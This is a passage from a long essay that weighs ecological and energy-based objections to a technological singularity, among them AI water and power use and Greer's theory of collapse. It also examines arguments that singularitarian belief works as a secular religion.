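Peacock could answer that he is more concerned with the state of the planet than with data centres. Failed harvests, mass migration or a war over resources could disrupt the few factories that make advanced chips. Such a disruption is possible, but he would have to show that it is likely to stop AI research within two decades. AI takes a small share of the world's energy, and its owners can outbid most other buyers. If energy became scarce, poor households and countries would probably go without long before the leading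 laboratories did.

### The water dispute in *Empire of AI*

Data centres use water to cool their servers, and the power stations that supply them use more. In 2025, figures for this water use set off a public dispute over *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI. WIRED (2025) describes her critic, Andy Masley, as the head of an effective altruism organization in Washington. Effective altruism has close ties to the Rationalist community.

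Hao wrote that Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, calculated that this comparison implies that each resident uses 0.2 litres a day, less than a person needs to drink. He suspected that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger.

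He was right. Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave the wrong unit, took responsibility for not checking the figure against common sense, and corrected it. Google's filing allowed the data centre to use 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. That is about 4.5% more than all the residents used in 2019, which was about 5.10 billion litres.

Masley also objected to Hao's statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she relied on had projected that AI would withdraw that much from water sources, most of which power stations soon return. They expected only about a tenth of it to evaporate. Hao changed the wording to "use" and clarified that the total includes water for generating electricity.

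Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres a second. Masley says this is a legal maximum for the worst conditions, and that a Google data centre in Oregon with a similar permit used only about 20% of it. He therefore estimates that the Chilean project would have raised demand on the local water system, which serves about 650,000 people, by about 3%. Hao replies that nobody knows how far below its limit an unbuilt data centre would run, and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48% increase for three data centres in Spain. Hao's corrected sentence, which says "could use", is accurate, but readers who don't know that the figure is a maximum will probably take it for normal use, which Masley's estimate describes better.

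Masley deserves credit for finding the error, and he commended Hao for her direct response. The correction removes the most alarming number in the debate but leaves a real local issue, since Chile was in a long drought at the time. Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's calculation that American data centres accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, but a national figure doesn't show how one large data centre affects a dry town.

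Engineers can also usually avoid the limit on water by spending more. After an environmental court ruled against part of the Cerrillos permit in 2024, Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design, which generally takes more electricity. A water shortage can therefore determine where a company builds and what it pays, but it is unlikely to stop machines from overtaking us.

### Efficiency and the rebound

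The roboticist Alan Winfield tried to estimate how much energy it would take to create a superhuman machine by artificial evolution. According to Elektor's *Is Energy Cost The Limiting Factor To Creating Artificial Intelligence?*, he calculated that the evolution of humans took at least 8,000 exajoules, compared with world energy use of 539 exajoules in 2010. He concluded that evolving a comparable mind in a computer would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

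Engineers have found methods that use much less energy. Our World in Data cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a large language model released in 2025, took 0.31 TWh, about one seven-millionth of Winfield's figure. Grok 4 is not a human mind, but the gap is so wide that we can infer little from evolution about how much energy AI needs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that human-level thinking is possible with little power.

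The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. Hardware alone cannot keep this up. Sandberg points to a physical minimum, the Landauer limit, for the energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules or so, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. When Sandberg wrote, the number of calculations computers could do per joule was doubling about every 1.57 years, and he expected them to reach the limit around 2048 if the trend lasted. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle avoid most of this energy use, though correcting errors would still require energy. Better software can also reach the same result with fewer calculations.

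Despite these gains, total electricity use has kept rising. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If energy per task fell tenfold in a year while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they must have done about fifteen times as much work. People also move on to tasks that use more energy. Google estimated that the median text query to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, while the IEA estimates that a request to a reasoning AI agent uses around 50 watt-hours, roughly 200 times as much.

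Rebound is good evidence against the claim that efficiency will shrink AI's environmental footprint, but much weaker evidence that energy limits will prevent a singularity. Because of the efficiency gains, the extra electricity powers far more computing than it would have before, which is what singularitarians hope for. A fixed supply of power would slow the construction of new data centres, but software could continue to improve on existing machines.

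Sandberg does not settle how much energy superintelligence would need. The amount may be modest if developing it takes a few good insights, but very large if it takes an enormous search through possible designs. This uncertainty prevents Peacock from showing that the available energy is too little and Kurzweil from showing that it is enough.

### New supply and a lighter economy

By Murphy's own estimate, solar panels on all the world's land would produce over 300 times the energy people use today. Data centres would need far less. If panels average 40 watts per square metre over the year, generating 950 TWh takes about 2,700 square kilometres of panels, a little more than the area of Luxembourg. The panels would also need power lines, overnight storage and space between them.

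Solar and nuclear power are therefore a convincing answer to the claim that the world will run out of energy for computing by 2045. They are less convincing for the next few years. Solar farms can be built quickly but may wait years for a grid connection, and most Western reactors have taken a decade or more to build. Turbines for on-site gas plants are scarce, and the IEA finds that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. The IEA still expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. AI may therefore add to emissions in the near term even if clean supply is ample in the long run.

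Tom Murphy thinks a full switch to renewables would not address the larger danger, because cheap clean energy would let people keep clearing forests, mining and fishing at the present rate or faster. He regards greenhouse gases as a minor part of the ecological damage. Dave Murphy agrees that the damage is serious but expects a long period of muddling through, in which growth alternates with stagnation while the energy system changes. On his account, a slowdown in AI would be likely at times, but not a permanent halt.

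Optimists reply that an economy can grow without using more materials and energy. Murphy's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011) reports that the world economy has grown by about 5% a year since 1950 and energy use by 2.9%. Energy use per unit of output has therefore fallen by about 2% a year, a rate that would cut it to an eighth over a century. But total energy use rose throughout, and the effect on the biosphere depends on the total. Murphy also attributes part of the gap between the two growth rates to efficiency gains, which cannot continue forever.

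The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy use by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of the growth would come in services and in rich countries. This estimate assumes an economy much like today's. If AI multiplied output many times over and people spent the gains on travel, buildings and robots, material use could easily track growth more closely again.

### AI's possible help with climate

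AI may also reduce environmental damage. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030. AI could also help find better materials for batteries and solar cells, but nobody can reliably estimate how much such discoveries would help.

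The saving depends on companies and governments adopting the tools, and they have been slow. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that policies to encourage AI in the energy sector cover less than half of world energy demand. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their greatest barrier. Rebound would also cancel some of the saving, since a factory that spends less on energy can cut its prices and sell more.

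For now, this evidence supports Peacock's advice not to rely on AI for a rescue. A more intelligent machine could design a better grid, but people would still have to approve, pay for and build the power lines. A 3% energy saving would also do very little for wild species, which are declining mainly because people clear their habitats and hunt or fish them.

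## Judging technology by an ecological view of history

Peacock's advice not to rely on AI for a rescue leaves open what people should expect instead. Some ecological critics give up the idea of progress. They expect industrial civilization to follow the many earlier societies that grew, ran short of something and shrank, and they judge a machine partly by whether people could keep it running during the decline. The American writer John Michael Greer has developed this view in the most detail. He led a modern Druid order for twelve years, and in 2006 he started a blog about the end of cheap energy, The Archdruid Report.

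### Problems, predicaments and the two myths

Greer distinguishes problems, which have at least a potential solution, from predicaments, which have none. People can only live with a predicament, such as death, well or badly. In Resilience's *The recovery of the human* (2012), he classes oil depletion as a predicament. Nobody can extract a limitless supply from a finite planet, and he thinks no other source can replace the cheap, concentrated energy that oil has provided.

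The first of these reasons is certain, but the second is a claim about engineering, and most of the argument depends on it. If solar or nuclear power can do the work of oil, then depletion is a solvable problem after all. Singularitarians draw the line elsewhere, and many of them think that even ageing is a solvable problem.

Greer says that belief in progress works as a religion. People trust machines as earlier generations trusted gods, he argues, and treat anyone who turns down a new device as a heretic. In *Looking to the Past to Reinvent the Future*, he told Arnsperger and Soltysik Monnet (2022) that the myth of progress depends on the myth of apocalypse. If people think the only choices are utopia and ruin, anyone who doubts utopia seems to want ruin, and the fact that ruin hasn't come seems to prove that we are progressing. In Resilience's *The Hesperotechnic Phase*, he rejects the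 neoprimitivists, who treat technology as an original sin and the loss of civilization as redemption.

This may explain why people find some forecasts attractive, but it cannot show that the forecasts are false, because someone can believe in a singularity for religious reasons and still be right.

Greer predicts a slow, uneven decline over many generations, rather than a singularity or a sudden collapse. He calls this decline the Long Descent and thinks it began decades ago. As evidence, he says that an American family of four with one working-class income could live comfortably in 1972 but would probably be homeless in 2022. He exaggerates, because although housing and medical care have become much harder to afford, most such families have homes, and Americans live more than seven years longer than they did in 1972. Where living standards have stagnated, wage bargaining, housing policy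 and taxes are at least as likely to be responsible as scarce energy.

### Catabolic collapse

In biology, catabolism is the breakdown of tissue for energy. Greer borrowed the term for *How Civilizations Fall* (2005), which he put online after several attempts to find a peer-reviewed journal that would consider it. His theory starts with three stocks. Resources are what a society could still take from nature, such as unmined ore. Capital is everything it already uses and can use again, including buildings, trained workers, institutions and knowledge. Waste is whatever it has used up. Production combines resources with existing capital, creating new capital and waste.

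Capital wears out, so a society has to keep producing just to stay as it is. Greer writes this maintenance requirement as:

M(p) = W(p) + W(c)

Here W(p) is the capital used up in production, and W(c) is the capital lost in other ways, as when stored food spoils. The society expands if C(p), the new capital produced, is greater than M(p), holds steady if the two are equal, and contracts if C(p) is smaller. Expansion tends to undermine itself because all capital decays but only some of it helps produce more capital.

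How far a society contracts depends on whether it uses resources faster than nature and new discoveries replace them. Suppose a society has 100 units of capital, loses a tenth of its capital to wear each year, and can make only 8 new units a year. If its resources renew themselves and production stays at 8, capital stops falling at 80 units, because a tenth of 80 is 8. Greer calls this a maintenance crisis. If depletion reduces production by 5% a year, capital keeps falling, and he calls this a depletion crisis.

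| Year | Capital left, resources renewed | Capital left, resources depleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 87 | 75 |
| 20 | 82 | 50 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 |

The second decline would be even faster in Greer's full account, because losing capital also reduces production. A society can gain time by giving up things that need a lot of maintenance and produce little. If this society abandoned 30 units of palaces and distant garrisons at the start, its maintenance would fall to 7, less than the 8 it produces. But with depletion, production would drop below 7 in the third year, and the society would have to abandon something else. Greer therefore expects decline to come in steps, with a crisis followed by a period of stability at a lower level and then another crisis.

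He finds the pattern in Rome, also Tainter's example, after conquest stopped paying for the empire. The western half took 310 years to fall after the first major breakdown in 166 CE. It had a third of the eastern half's revenue and more than twice as much northern frontier to defend. The East shed huge maintenance costs by separating from the West and survived for nearly another thousand years. Imperial China went through repeated maintenance crises but recovered because its farming was sustainable, while the lowland Maya exhausted their soil and abandoned scores of cities.

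These cases support Greer's claim that collapse is usually slow. Tainter defined collapse as taking no more than a few decades, but by his own dates the seven collapses that Greer lists took between 100 and 550 years. The cases give weaker support to the mechanism Greer proposes. He adds up grain, priests and engineering knowledge as if they were one quantity, and admits that he has not attempted the careful measurement that prediction would need. Without that measurement, a historian can describe almost any decline as production falling short of maintenance.

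Greer's model also contains a way out, though he doesn't think it will work. People can invent substitutes for resources, and these count toward the rate at which resources are replaced. He expects invention to bring diminishing returns until society has only what nature renews. Nature renews almost no oil, but sunlight supplies thousands of times the energy people use. By his own reasoning, a solar-powered society would face a maintenance crisis at worst, unless it ran short of some other essential material.

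### Rosie the Riveter and HAL 9000

Greer argued in *The twilight of the machine* (2010), published on Resilience, that if cheap energy is temporary, so is the advantage of machines over people. He made the case by comparing Rosie the Riveter, the factory worker of American wartime posters, with an assembly-line robot he named HAL 9000.

HAL, the riveting machine, needs a steady supply of electricity at the right voltage, special lubricants and spare parts, including computer chips that only a very complex factory can make. Rosie, the human riveter, needs food and eight hours' sleep. Replacing HAL takes mines, smelters and several factories, while Rosie can produce her own replacement, though it takes most of two decades. Rosie can also find another job when nobody needs rivets any more, whereas HAL is scrapped. Economists call HAL more efficient because they measure output per worker. Greer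 thinks that measure makes no sense in a world with plenty of workers and little of anything else.

He predicted that human labor would again be abundant and cheap, and that real wages in rich countries would keep falling toward Third World levels. He recommended tools that make workers more productive over machines that replace them. One example was the slide rule, which needs no power and which a good cabinetmaker can make.

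His office example shows how far energy prices would have to rise. If a clerk and a secretary cost $5 a day and a computer uses $10 of electricity, he wrote, businesses will hire the people. A desktop computer that draws 100 watts for eight hours uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours. For that to cost $10, electricity would have to be $12.50 a kilowatt-hour, around 70 times what American households pay.

Stuart Staniford, a computer scientist who also wrote about oil supply, replied on 9 April in *Robots vs Relocalists* (2010). He imagined two societies with the same land and climate, and no fossil fuels. Relocalista is a nation of vegetarian gardeners who work by hand. Singularitaria has no people at all, only intelligent machines powered by solar panels. He then calculated how much of the sunlight each could turn into physical work:

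- Relocalista: crops store about 1% of the sunlight as usable food, and muscles turn about 20% of that into work, which makes 0.2%.
- Singularitaria: panels convert 10%, the grid loses 6.5% of that, and motors turn 85% of the rest into work, which makes about 8%. For mobile robots, battery losses reduce it to about 7%.

The machines therefore have about 40 times as much energy for work. Greer objected by email that Staniford had left out the energy needed to maintain and replace the machines. Staniford agreed that he had counted only operating energy, and promised to return to the question. He added that raising children and supporting the old would also take a noticeable part of Relocalista's energy.

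Staniford wins the argument about energy. With a lead of 40 to 1, Singularitaria could use 97% of its energy for repairs and replacements and still have slightly more left than the gardeners, even if the gardeners used none for maintenance. Good solar panels now convert about 20% of sunlight, which doubles the lead.

Greer's stronger point is that robots depend on supply chains. Surplus electricity cannot help a robot if the factory that makes its chips has closed, and a gardener doesn't need that factory. Staniford avoids this difficulty by assuming that machines can already run every mine and workshop they depend on. He also assumes that the gardeners have no solar panels or motors, though people in a poorer future would surely use whatever they could still repair.

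The energy comparison is closer for office work. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so it uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours of food energy in eight hours. The IEA estimates that each request to a reasoning agent takes 50 watt-hours, so the same energy would power sixteen requests. But growing and delivering food takes much more energy than the food contains, and *De-Industrial Techno-Optimism*, heliotroph's sympathetic reply to Greer, also counts the energy for the worker's house and car. By that standard, heliotroph expects machines to need less energy than people in various jobs within a decade.

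Kevin Carson, a writer on decentralised economies, also challenged Greer. In P2P Foundation's *More on John Michael Greer*, he argues that digital networks make a less resource-intensive economy possible. A country may give up its landlines because it is in decline or because people have switched to mobile phones. This is a weakness in a theory that treats shedding capital as a symptom of decline, although the recent growth of data centres shows that digital technology can also use a lot of resources.

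### Staniford's ranking

A few weeks later, Staniford ranked the threats that worried him in *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (2010), also on Resilience. He argued that each threat was more serious for humanity than those to its right in the title, and that its main effects would come later.

He put the financial crisis last because people can renegotiate debts. A shortage of oil is physical, but high prices would force everyone to use less, and efficiency gains of a few percent a year would be enough. He considered climate change worse because the people who cause it face no similar price pressure to cut back. But engineers know how to build clean power, and Western societies are good at innovation. He put the singularity first because innovation causes it, so more innovation would only hasten it.

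Staniford doubted Kurzweil's dates for the singularity and his promise that it would be good for ordinary people. He pointed out that companies buy machines when it pays, whatever the effect on human welfare. Machine workers would have no rights, would never go home and could be copied. He therefore expected a singularity to bring the employment rate to zero, and extrapolated the falling employment rate of American men aged 25 to 54 towards 2100.

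He also questioned whether scarce oil would bring jobs back. A security guard uses oil when he drives to work and may use more to fly to his daughter's wedding. The robot that replaces him needs only a little electricity, so an oil shortage might favor the robot.

On automation, events have so far favored Staniford. The world had about a million industrial robots in 2010 and more than four million by 2024, and American wages did not fall towards Third World levels. But his employment forecast has done badly. About 81% of the men it covered had jobs when he was writing, just after a deep recession, and by the mid-2020s the figure was around 86%. Machines took over many tasks but have not yet pushed most men out of work. His ranking is harder to test because he expected the worst effects of both climate change and the singularity to come later.

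### The peak-oil record

Staniford and Greer both expected peak oil, when world oil production would reach a maximum and then decline, as American production had in 1970. By May 2010 Staniford thought the case for a very early peak looked weak, but he found it "pretty much inconceivable" that the peak would come later than about 2030. Greer wrote in 2010 as if the age of cheap energy were already ending.

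In the 2010s, companies extracted oil and gas from American shale by fracking, which breaks rock with high-pressure fluid. A chart from the blog Economics from the Top Down (2026) shows combined production rising far above its 1970 peak. In *MuseLetter #390*, Heinberg (2025), a veteran of the peak-oil movement, concedes that forecasts of a world peak early this century were wrong. He adds that conventional production has been flat and that almost all the growth has come from unconventional sources, mainly American shale.

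Greer is less willing to concede. In Ecosophia's *The Fall and Rise of Peak Oil*, apparently written in 2025, he says events refuted only those who predicted a sudden apocalypse, and that his own group had expected each crisis to prompt a search for new fuels that would succeed for a time. He notes that conventional oil peaked in 2005 and says total liquid fuels peaked in 2018, though he allows they might rise again.

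World oil supply rose from around 100 million barrels a day in 2018 to 107.4 million in December 2025, an IEA figure given in Ship & Bunker's *Global Oil Supply Set to Rise Further in 2026 Despite Geopolitical Tensions* (2026). Greer may have been thinking of crude oil alone, which stayed below its late-2018 high for years. Even so, twenty years of rising supply is hard to count as a success for a movement that urged people to prepare for decline.

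His main defense is that a barrel is worth less than it used to be. A century ago, he writes, American producers spent the energy of one barrel to obtain 300, and now they obtain 10 to 40. But even a return of ten to one leaves nine-tenths of the energy, so the ratio would have to fall much further to cripple an industrial economy.

Greer had forecast an energy crisis for about 2022. He says the Covid pandemic prevented it by cutting demand, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought a severe energy crisis that year. He now thinks one is possible before 2030 and fairly certain before 2035. He also counts any disruption with similar effects, so the prediction is unlikely to prove wrong.

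War with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, causing what Rutgers University describes as the most severe oil supply disruption in modern history. North Sea crude still cost $136 a barrel in early October, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026). But world output recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day that month, and the IEA forecasts 108.1 million for 2027. The crisis showed how much people depend on oil, but it doesn't support Greer's theory, which relies on depletion, because depletion didn't cause it.

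His best evidence is how hard it is to keep oil output from falling. DW reports an IEA warning that without steady investment, output from existing fields would fall by about 8% a year, halving in little more than eight years. The physicist Antonio Turiel told DW that companies have already drilled the best sites in America's largest shale basin. If he is right, supply could peak by 2030, Staniford's limit, or soon after. Because electric cars are now widely available, a peak would do less damage than either man had reason to expect in 2010.

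### Limits that people choose

Greer expects nature to impose limits whatever people decide. Other critics fear that it won't, or won't soon enough, and want people to set the limits themselves.

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben argues that people should stop short of genetically redesigning their children and building machines to surpass themselves. A keen amateur runner, he values a marathon because finishing it tests the runner. If parents had engineered their child for endurance, the child could never be sure whose achievement it was. Competition would push other parents to do the same, and each round of improvements would make the last out of date. McKibben accepts medicine that treats the sick, but not changes that pass to later generations. As examples of societies that have limited technology, he cites the Amish, who decide as a community which technologies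 to adopt, and Japan, which largely gave up guns for more than two centuries.

Transhumanists reply that every generation thinks its limits are natural. Spectacles and contraception changed what people could expect from life, and few would give them up now. McKibben is more convincing about competition, because parents can be trapped in a race that none of them wanted. But his Japanese example shows how hard it is to stay out of such a race. Japan could do without guns only while it kept foreigners away, and it rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853.

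The philosopher Robert Frodeman sees a struggle between a party of infinity, which wants to remove every limit on human power, and a party of limit, which thinks limits guide us as well as restrain us. In *Response to Mark Coeckelbergh’s Review of Transhumanism*, Frodeman (2020) calls current science policy "transhumanism on the installment plan", since each grant and product takes us a little further towards a goal that few people would openly choose. He expects more technology to bring a global catastrophe, pleasures too strong to resist, or political control in exchange for comfort.

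Frodeman looks for a standard in the natural pace of human activities such as a conversation, a meal or an afternoon with a child. A machine that cooks the whole dinner may make the evening less meaningful. Many people will recognise this, but it is hard to turn into a rule, because a washing machine also speeds up an old human activity and almost nobody misses scrubbing clothes. Frodeman also applies the idea of limits to culture and defends some censorship, so his readers would have to trust whoever set the limits.

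Kurt Cobb, who writes about energy and the environment, argues in Resource Insights' *The singularity* (2008) that faith in technology turns people into "citizen-couch potatoes" who leave everything to the experts and wait for miracles. Greer makes the same complaint about people who say the answer is a thorium reactor that somebody else will have to build. In response to claims of inevitability, Cobb says that Americans largely stopped building nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

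Cobb's main example points to a different cause. He got the idea from a Thanksgiving conversation with his father, who thought technology would probably destroy civilization within a century but saw no way to stop it. That view is fatalism and has little to do with faith in technology. Yudkowsky believes in superintelligence as firmly as anyone, yet he campaigns to stop it. Greer, by contrast, writes that no policy can change the overall course of industrial society. He urges people to learn useful skills, but his readers have as good an excuse to avoid politics as Kurzweil's do.

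### One large data centre

Greer wants people to judge technologies one at a time. In his novel *Retrotopia*, residents of each district vote with their taxes for a level of technology between those of 1830 and 1950. His essays suggest questions to ask about any machine, such as whether people can fuel, maintain and repair it, and who depends on it.

A hypothetical AI data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. It costs $40 billion, with $25 billion for chips and servers that last five years and $15 billion for buildings and power equipment that last 25. These are round numbers for illustration.

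Powering it costs about $600 million a year at $70 a megawatt-hour. Maintaining it costs far more, because its owner has to set aside $5.6 billion a year, or 14% of the original investment, to replace equipment. Even if the price of electricity tripled, it would cost only a third as much as new equipment. Greer's emphasis on fuel therefore overlooks the larger expense, though his theory of maintenance describes it well. A company that borrowed to build such a place and then lost its investors could face a maintenance crisis within a few years.

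It does worst on repair. Local technicians can mend a pump or swap a failed server, but they cannot make a chip. Only a few factories produce the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and no replacements came, half would be gone in under seven years.

The data centre's owner depends on it for income, and the local council may too. Other dependents are harder to count, because a hospital or bank hundreds of miles away may rely on software that runs there. Greer warns that people who hand their thinking to machines give power to whoever owns the machines. How much this matters depends on whether they could go back to thinking for themselves. A firm can survive an outage if it has kept staff who know the work, but may not if it dismissed them five years ago.

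A trained model is also easier to save than the data center it runs in. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and smaller models run on an ordinary computer. Heliotroph thinks that people living off the grid could run one on solar power and use it as a store of knowledge. They would eventually need someone to make new computers, but keeping a computer that can last ten years on a shelf is a much smaller commitment than supplying a data center with a gigawatt of power.

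These questions reveal weaknesses that a benchmark score does not, but the answers are not enough to decide whether to build a technology. A hospital scanner or a vaccine factory would also fail the test of local repair, and few people would want to do without either. The answers would also change if machines could run the mines and chip factories themselves, as they do in Singularitaria. Greer thinks scarcity will come first. Nobody has built an automated industry that can reproduce itself, and until someone does, every data centre will depend on people who know how to keep it working.

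## The singularity as a secular religion

Greer says that belief in progress works as a religion, and many people have said the same of the singularity. They often jokingly call it "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase from a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod. Many evangelical Christians believe that Christ will lift the faithful off the Earth in the Rapture.

People who make the comparison may mean any of three things:

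- Singularitarian ideas descend from Christian ones. To show this, a historian has to trace who learned from whom.
- They share the structure of belief in the end of the world. To show this, a scholar has to find likenesses too specific to turn up between any two hopeful plans.
- People hold them for religious reasons. To show this, someone has to find out what drew particular people in and what would make them stop believing.

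Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a programmer who has never read the Bible could pick up a Christian idea from science fiction and believe it because a graph appears to support it.

### From monks to machines

The longest version of the descent claim is in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) by Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto. He starts in the ninth century, when Christian thinkers began to connect the practical arts with redemption. People first sought to improve those arts, he argues, because they thought the end of the world was near and hoped that knowledge would restore what Adam lost in Eden. His later chapters follow these hopes into atomic weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI, whose advocates he describes as eloquent about immortality and resurrection by machine.

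Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble may have cause and effect reversed. The reviewer argues that people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian culture they had to show that true religion approved, or their neighbors might suspect them of worldliness or magic. A monk who praised a watermill in religious language fits both accounts, so to support his own, Noble would need cases in which belief changed what people built.

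*God in the Machine* (O'Gieblyn, 2017), an essay in the *Guardian*, traces a shorter history. The word "transhuman" entered English in an 1814 translation of Dante, in the passage where his flesh changes as he rises into heaven. In the late nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic, argued that people should raise the dead themselves, through knowledge and shared labor. In 1949 the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined a global network of machines through which human minds would merge and finally unite with God at what he called the Omega Point. His friend Julian Huxley removed God from the scheme and in 1951 called the result transhumanism.

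Teilhard's friendship with Huxley is the kind of evidence a historian needs to connect transhumanism to Christianity. Dante's use of the word "trasumanar" doesn't establish that connection, because a word can survive without the belief that produced it. Huxley was also a eugenicist, and transhumanism's roots in eugenics matter more to Gebru and Torres than its Christian ones.

The evidence linking Kurzweil's ideas to religious thought is mostly resemblance. In *Theologies of Information*, Wiley (2017) compares Kurzweil's six epochs of history with the six stages in Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, which the Catholic Church did not let Teilhard publish in his lifetime.

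| Stage | Teilhard | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Earth | Physics and chemistry |
| 2 | Life | Biology |
| 3 | Brains | Brains |
| 4 | Humankind | Technology |
| 5 | A web of thought around the Earth | The singularity |
| 6 | Cosmic consciousness | The universe "wakes up" |

Wiley calls the overlap between Kurzweil and Teilhard almost exact. But anyone summarising natural history will put matter before life and life before brains, so the first three rows don't show that Kurzweil borrowed from Teilhard, and the fourth doesn't match. The last two do need explaining, because the idea of a universe that becomes conscious is unusual. Wiley says that Kurzweil's 2005 book never mentions Teilhard, though Kurzweil can hardly have missed him, since *Wired* and other admirers had made Teilhard fashionable in the 1990s. That omission is poor evidence of borrowing, however. Kurzweil may have got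 the idea through the physicist Frank Tipler, who openly took the Omega Point from Teilhard and, a decade before Kurzweil's book, described intelligence filling the universe and resurrecting the dead by computer.

In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes, himself a transhumanist, traces the movement to ancient wishes, found in many cultures, to transform human life. He argues that people expressed these wishes through religion and magic until the Enlightenment turned them into practical projects. If he is right, transhumanism shares its origins with Christianity rather than descending from it.

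The claim of descent from religion holds up fairly well for transhumanism. It is plausible for Kurzweil but weak for I. J. Good, whose argument from machine design has no theological step.

### Geraci's parallels

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, avoids most of these difficulties by comparing structures. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live there. His material is popular science, above all the books of Kurzweil and of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who proposed in *Mind Children* (1988) that people copy their minds into machines. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, fills in the parallels:

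- The present is corrupt. Ancient writers saw good people suffering under evil powers. Moravec and Kurzweil see minds trapped in bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die.
- A break is coming soon and nothing can prevent it. God has ordained it in the ancient texts, while in the modern ones evolution and accelerating technology guarantee it.
- A new world follows. The ancient writers expected a kingdom free of evil, and their modern counterparts expect cyberspace and then a cosmos that has become one vast thinking computer.
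- People receive new bodies. In place of glorified, angelic ones, they get robot bodies and later virtual ones.
- The dead return. Moravec and Kurzweil think a person is a pattern, so a good enough simulation of a dead person would be that person.

Some of these similarities are too general to be strong evidence. A campaign for a malaria vaccine also describes present suffering, a change expected within years and healthier bodies afterwards. But it does not promise to raise the dead or wake the universe, or claim that success is certain. Geraci's argument depends on those more specific claims, and it is convincing for Moravec and Kurzweil.

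The largest difference from Christianity is that Kurzweil's immortality is open to anyone alive when it arrives, whereas salvation in most Christian teaching depends on faith or conduct. The religious pattern also fits some singularitarians badly. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains, not to leave their bodies. Yudkowsky neither promises salvation nor treats the singularity as inevitable. He thinks that a superintelligence will probably kill everyone and that people could still choose not to build it.

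Geraci uses Japan to show that another culture can imagine robots differently. In the Shinto tradition, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured things, and when factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Japanese writers therefore had religious ideas about robots without expecting the world to end. This suggests that religion shapes people's hopes for machines, although Japan and America differ in too many other ways for one comparison to isolate the cause.

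Geraci also thinks the pattern has spread from books into religious life. His 2010 article describes transhumanism as a new religious system with growing membership. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, published in Religion Dispatches, he calls it "the emergence of a genuine religious tradition", with sacred books and with health routines meant to keep people alive until they can upload their minds. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) says Kurzweil's successors make the same promises.

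### Gray's myth and Blumenberg's objection

The British philosopher John Gray extends the structural claim to politics. In *Black Mass* (2007) he argues that Jacobins, Bolsheviks, Nazis and American neoconservatives all inherited a Christian myth in which history ends with a final transformation that removes the flaws of human life, though they dropped God from it. Gray thinks the myth is dangerous because people who expect a perfect future will excuse almost anything done to reach it.

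Gray's *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) tells the story of Leonid Krasin, a Soviet engineer and minister who believed that science would one day resurrect the dead, and who tried to preserve Lenin's body by freezing it in 1924. The equipment failed, and others embalmed the body instead. The book ends with Kurzweil, whom Gray sees as another man trying to escape death through science.

Krasin is a better precedent for Kurzweil than the Jacobins are. A theory that covers Robespierre, Hitler, George W. Bush's advisers and Kurzweil may describe something they share, but it doesn't help much in predicting what any one of them will do. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg found such comparisons too loose long before anyone applied them to AI. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), he answered Karl Löwith, who had treated the modern idea of progress as a secular form of Christian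 hope. Blumenberg argued that Christians expect the end of the world to come from outside history, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing, and they can check it as they go.

His distinction fits Kurzweil's argument better than Geraci's does, because Kurzweil extrapolates from measured trends and doesn't rely on anything intervening from outside them. But Geraci's account better describes the parts of Kurzweil's books about the universe waking up, where Kurzweil has no measurements left to extrapolate from.

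### O'Gieblyn's conversion

O'Gieblyn explains why one person, herself, believed in the singularity, which the other two claims cannot do. At Bible school she had learned to divide history into stages that end with Christ's return. She lost her faith, and a few years later, in 2006, a bartender lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book also divided history into stages and put her near the last one. She carried it everywhere, though she was afraid of people seeing it.

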